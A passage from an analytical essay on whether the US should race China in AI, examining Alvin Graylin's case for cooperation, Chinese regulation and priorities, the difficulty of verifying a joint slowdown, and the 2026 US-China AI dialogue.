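A business can run R1's weights on its own computer without sending DeepSeek anything, but if it gives a cloud-based agent access to its accounts, it has to trust the company that operates the agent. A presenter worried about national security would likely mention that risk. R Street Institute criticized a bill from Senator Josh Hawley that would have banned imports and exports of AI technology between the US and China. Under such a law, many of the show's demonstrations of Chinese tools could have become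 advice to break the law. The Manus notes suggest that the hosts treated it as a business tool. They may still have worried about China, but that probably wasn't their main concern that day.

### How far behind China is now

The doubt about generalising from one unusual lab has faded. In November 2025 Willison quoted Lambert's judgement that many Chinese companies had come close to the best open models in only six months, some of them having started after DeepSeek's breakthrough. Willison (2026) described DeepSeek's V4 as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price". Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Sacks used as an argument against broad regulation, prompted talk of a second DeepSeek moment that summer. The CSIS podcast episode *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face, Kimi K3's "DeepSeek Moment"* discussed the questions about distillation and export controls that R1 had raised.

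Lambert's six months is the time newcomers took to approach the best open models. It doesn't show how far those models were behind the best closed American ones. Amodei's seven to ten months for V3 did compare China with America, but it was one executive's judgement of one model. Comparing published models also misses anything a lab has built but not released.

Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment in 2025, more than Alibaba plans to spend over three years. Brookings traces the Chinese labs' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as export controls, so lifting the controls would remove only part of the shortage.

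The longer America's lead, the longer it can delay releasing models for safety reasons without falling behind. With a three-month lead, for example, American models would still be ahead after the few days' delay that Scott Alexander expected from safety tests. But if labs had to wait six months before release, the best model available to the public could well be Chinese, even if American labs had better ones they had not yet released.

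## Cooperation or competition: Alvin Graylin's appearance on the show

Two weeks after Midha's visit, *The Next Wave* hosted Alvin Wang Graylin, who thinks the United States and China should stop racing. Graylin was then a vice-president of HTC, which makes virtual-reality headsets, and had written *Our Next Reality*, a book about where AI might lead. His argument mainly concerns whether there is anything decisive to win (premise 1) and whether both countries could slow down together (premise 4).

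### Four minutes on China

The Next Wave released *What Exactly is Extended Reality and How Will It Affect Your Job?* on 30 July 2024. The episode runs for almost 50 minutes, and most of it is about virtual worlds, jobs and education. The segment listed as "US-China rivalry in AI calls for cooperation" lasts about four minutes, from 33:08 to 37:06.

The entry doesn't name a speaker, but the view matches what Graylin has said elsewhere. On TED Radio Hour's *why the U.S. and China should work together on AI* (2025), he predicted that AI would bring either humanity's demise or an era of abundance, and called on the two countries to end their arms race. Lands's show aired the view, but his response to it is not on record.

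### Graylin's case against the race

Graylin set out his argument at length after Donald Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He had just heard Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis say they would like to slow down but couldn't, because China wouldn't. Graylin called this "complete BS".

His evidence is that China already regulates AI more than America or Europe does. He says developers there must get a model certified before release, and the Cyberspace Administration of China has checked more than 700 of them. Other rules cover the labelling of AI-generated content, the origin of training data, addictive products and chatbots that pose as girlfriends or boyfriends. Labs are also liable for harm they cause. Graylin concludes that regulation need not hold America back either, since in China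 it "really hasn't slowed them down that much".

That last remark helps him against premise 3, because it suggests that rules slow labs down very little, as Scott Alexander also found. But it weakens his answer to Amodei and Hassabis, because if the rules have barely slowed Chinese labs, they aren't evidence that China would accept a real slowdown. They do show that Beijing is willing to make its companies wait for permission, which any joint slowdown would require. Some of the checks concern propaganda, though, and a government that is strict about political messages may still be relaxed about losing control of a powerful system.

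The US administration has also been willing to delay American models without waiting for China to do the same, even though it talks of winning the race. Graylin points out that within days of a supposedly voluntary executive order in June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to take a model offline because of possible cybersecurity threats. Two weeks later, OpenAI needed government approval for each customer of a new model.

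Graylin also doubts the strong version of premise 1, in which AGI quickly improves itself into a superintelligence. Intelligence alone doesn't produce knowledge, he argues, because new discoveries need data, tools and experiments, which all take time. He says the lead on performance tests changes every week or two, and that China comes within 2% or 3% of American scores while spending $50 billion to $80 billion a year, compared with more than $1 trillion for the US.

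The point about experiments is strong for medicine or materials, where somebody has to run a trial or build a sample, but weaker for software, because a program can test its own code in seconds. Improving AI is largely a software problem. The small gap in test scores shows that China has kept up so far, but people who expect a sudden take-off think that small leads will start to matter when AI can do most of the research.

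He has a second reason for thinking that an advanced model wouldn't let one country dominate the other. America and China have pointed weapons at each other for decades without using them, because each fears retaliation, and he expects the same restraint with AI. That restraint depends on both sides being able to retaliate, which a decisive strategic advantage would prevent, so his comparison assumes that neither country will gain such an advantage.

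Lands's show did discuss the idea that Graylin rejects. The notes HubSpot published for the show's November 2024 episode on Trump, which had no guest, include entries on AGI arriving "around 2025-2027" and on AGI leading to ASI, or artificial superintelligence. At least one host therefore seems to have taken a short timeline seriously enough to discuss it. The notes don't connect that timeline to China or show which host expected what.

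### What cooperation would involve

Graylin thinks that hackers and terrorists are a more certain danger than either government, and most of his proposals target them. He wants hotlines so that neither country mistakes a terrorist attack for an attack by the other. He also wants each to warn the other about security holes in its banks and power grids. The machines that synthesise proteins and viruses come almost entirely from China or America, so he suggests that both countries require the machines to block dangerous sequences. He argues that controls on large AI models wouldn't be enough for this, since AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has only 93 million parameters and runs on a laptop.

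None of these measures would slow AI development, so someone who accepts the whole race argument could support them all, much as the United States and the Soviet Union kept a hotline while building missiles. These measures show that the two countries can cooperate while competing, but premise 4 is about agreements that would slow both of them.

Graylin goes further by proposing a "CERN for AI", in which labs would pool their resources to build one very capable model, then adapt it for their own customers. CERN is the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together because none wants to build its own giant accelerator. Graylin estimates that about a hundred labs are now training similar models, and says this duplication is straining supplies of chips, memory and energy. A gigawatt of data-centre capacity used to cost $10 billion to $12 billion and now costs $45 billion to $50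 billion.

A joint US-China project would remove much of the reason to race, but it might not slow AI development, because existing data centres working together could train a more powerful model than any one lab can. It would also require American companies to share their most valuable work with Chinese rivals, and each government would have to trust that the other had no separate secret project.

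### What China wants

Graylin says China is running a different race. He says its AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through 70% of industry within four or five years and 90% within nine or ten. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, also emphasises deployment and manufacturing.

Graylin's best evidence is that the Chinese government declined when Washington offered to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Graylin thinks the H200 is about twice as good as Huawei's chips, and he argues that a government desperate to reach AGI first would have bought it. Beijing preferred to guarantee customers for its own chipmakers, even if that delayed its labs by a few months.

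The refusal is good evidence that Beijing doesn't expect the next few months to decide everything, but weaker evidence that China isn't competing at the frontier. A country preparing for a contest of ten or twenty years would also want chips that no foreign government could cut off. Graylin, who worked in China for about two decades, says that the day after American sanctions began, officials were calling his friends in the chip industry and offering money.

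DeepSeek also fits Graylin's view that the Chinese government has no master plan. He says that officials hardly knew of the company before its V3 and R1 models, and that they scolded its founder for giving such a good model away, then changed their minds when the world liked it. But the lack of a plan is only partly reassuring, because a lab can pursue AGI without the state asking it to. Graylin thinks only one or two Chinese labs share the American obsession with AGI, but even one well-funded lab could be enough to worry Washington.

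Outsiders can read China's published plans and talk to its researchers, but they can't easily observe its military projects or predict what its leadership would do if AGI seemed close. The China specialists Selina Xu and Matt Sheehan discussed Western misconceptions about Chinese AI in the Center for Humane Technology's *America and China Are Racing to Different AI Futures* (2025). The programme describes their account as defying "both hawkish fears and naive optimism". That seems the right level of confidence, because published policy is good evidence of present priorities, but those priorities can change faster than data centres can be built. The Chinese government changed its position on open models within months.

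If China cares mostly about factories, it might be less likely to gamble on superintelligence. But it might still use its existing AI for censorship and surveillance and sell those tools abroad, so the rest of premise 2 remains unresolved.

### Three races

Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, separates three races: to build the most capable models, to adopt AI at home, and to get other countries to adopt it. A country can lead one while losing another. America leads in model capability, though people dispute by how much. China's AI+ Initiative is mostly about adoption at home. Open-weight models help China with adoption abroad, and Graylin counts about 200,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

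Slowing down would affect each race differently. A pause in training frontier models would shrink America's lead in capability, but hospitals and factories could keep adopting existing models. A law like Colorado's, aimed at users of AI, would slow adoption but not training. The third race depends on price and openness as well as quality, so American labs could lose foreign customers even without slowing down.

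Lands is not known to have discussed any of these as a contest with China. His show covered adoption as a practical matter for businesses. One episode, from April 2024, was titled "The Large Language Model Race", but its notes mention OpenAI, Google and Meta and no Chinese company.

### The case against slowing down alone

Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, makes the best reply to people who want America to be more careful. He argues that if only one side is cautious, the threat from the other grows. The two dangers are AI that its own developers can't control and a rival with better AI. If America slows down alone, it makes its own accidents less likely, but a Chinese accident could still harm everyone, and China gains ground.

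This argument is convincing against a long unilateral pause, but it has little force against a safety test that takes a week. It doesn't count against a joint slowdown, which would make accidents less likely in both countries without letting either gain on the other. Anyone who opposes slowing down only because China would take advantage should welcome an agreement that stopped China from doing so, as long as there was a way to check compliance.

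Checking would be difficult. Inspectors could look for the large data centres that train frontier models, since tens of thousands of chips need a lot of power and cooling. But Graylin himself says most recent gains have come from better methods. He estimates that ten times the compute might halve a model's error rate, while changing one line of code can bring a five- or tenfold improvement. If so, inspectors could count every chip correctly and still miss a lab that was making rapid progress.

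He also describes a Chinese food-delivery company that trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Huawei chips and released it without warning. Washington can't trace those chips through Nvidia's sales records. The example shows that a large project can surprise outsiders, but nobody was inspecting Chinese data centres at the time, and a treaty could require companies to declare their training runs.

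Premise 1 determines how good the checks have to be. If a secret lead of six months could win the race for good, inspectors would have to catch cheating within six months, and both governments would be strongly tempted to cheat. If a lead brings only a temporary advantage, a country that discovers the cheating late can still catch up. The belief in a finish line therefore makes the race more urgent and an agreement harder to keep. If Graylin is right to doubt that there is one, his hopes for cooperation are more realistic.

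### The US-China dialogue in late 2026

After Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Scott Bessent said that the two governments would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). This is close to what Graylin wants. The governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

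During Xi's state visit later that week, the governments agreed to hold another exchange in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They didn't agree on a name. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) pointed out that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

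Bessent wanted the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Pre-release checks would be a natural place to start, since both governments have already delayed models at home. But by 17 November, neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after a warning. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Chan suggested starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but thought distrust could hinder even those.

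Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to Michelle Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

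The dialogue disproves the crude form of premise 4, that Washington and Beijing can't agree on anything about AI. It hasn't tested the premise itself, because neither government has publicly offered to slow down if the other does. There is no known public confirmation that the November round of talks took place.
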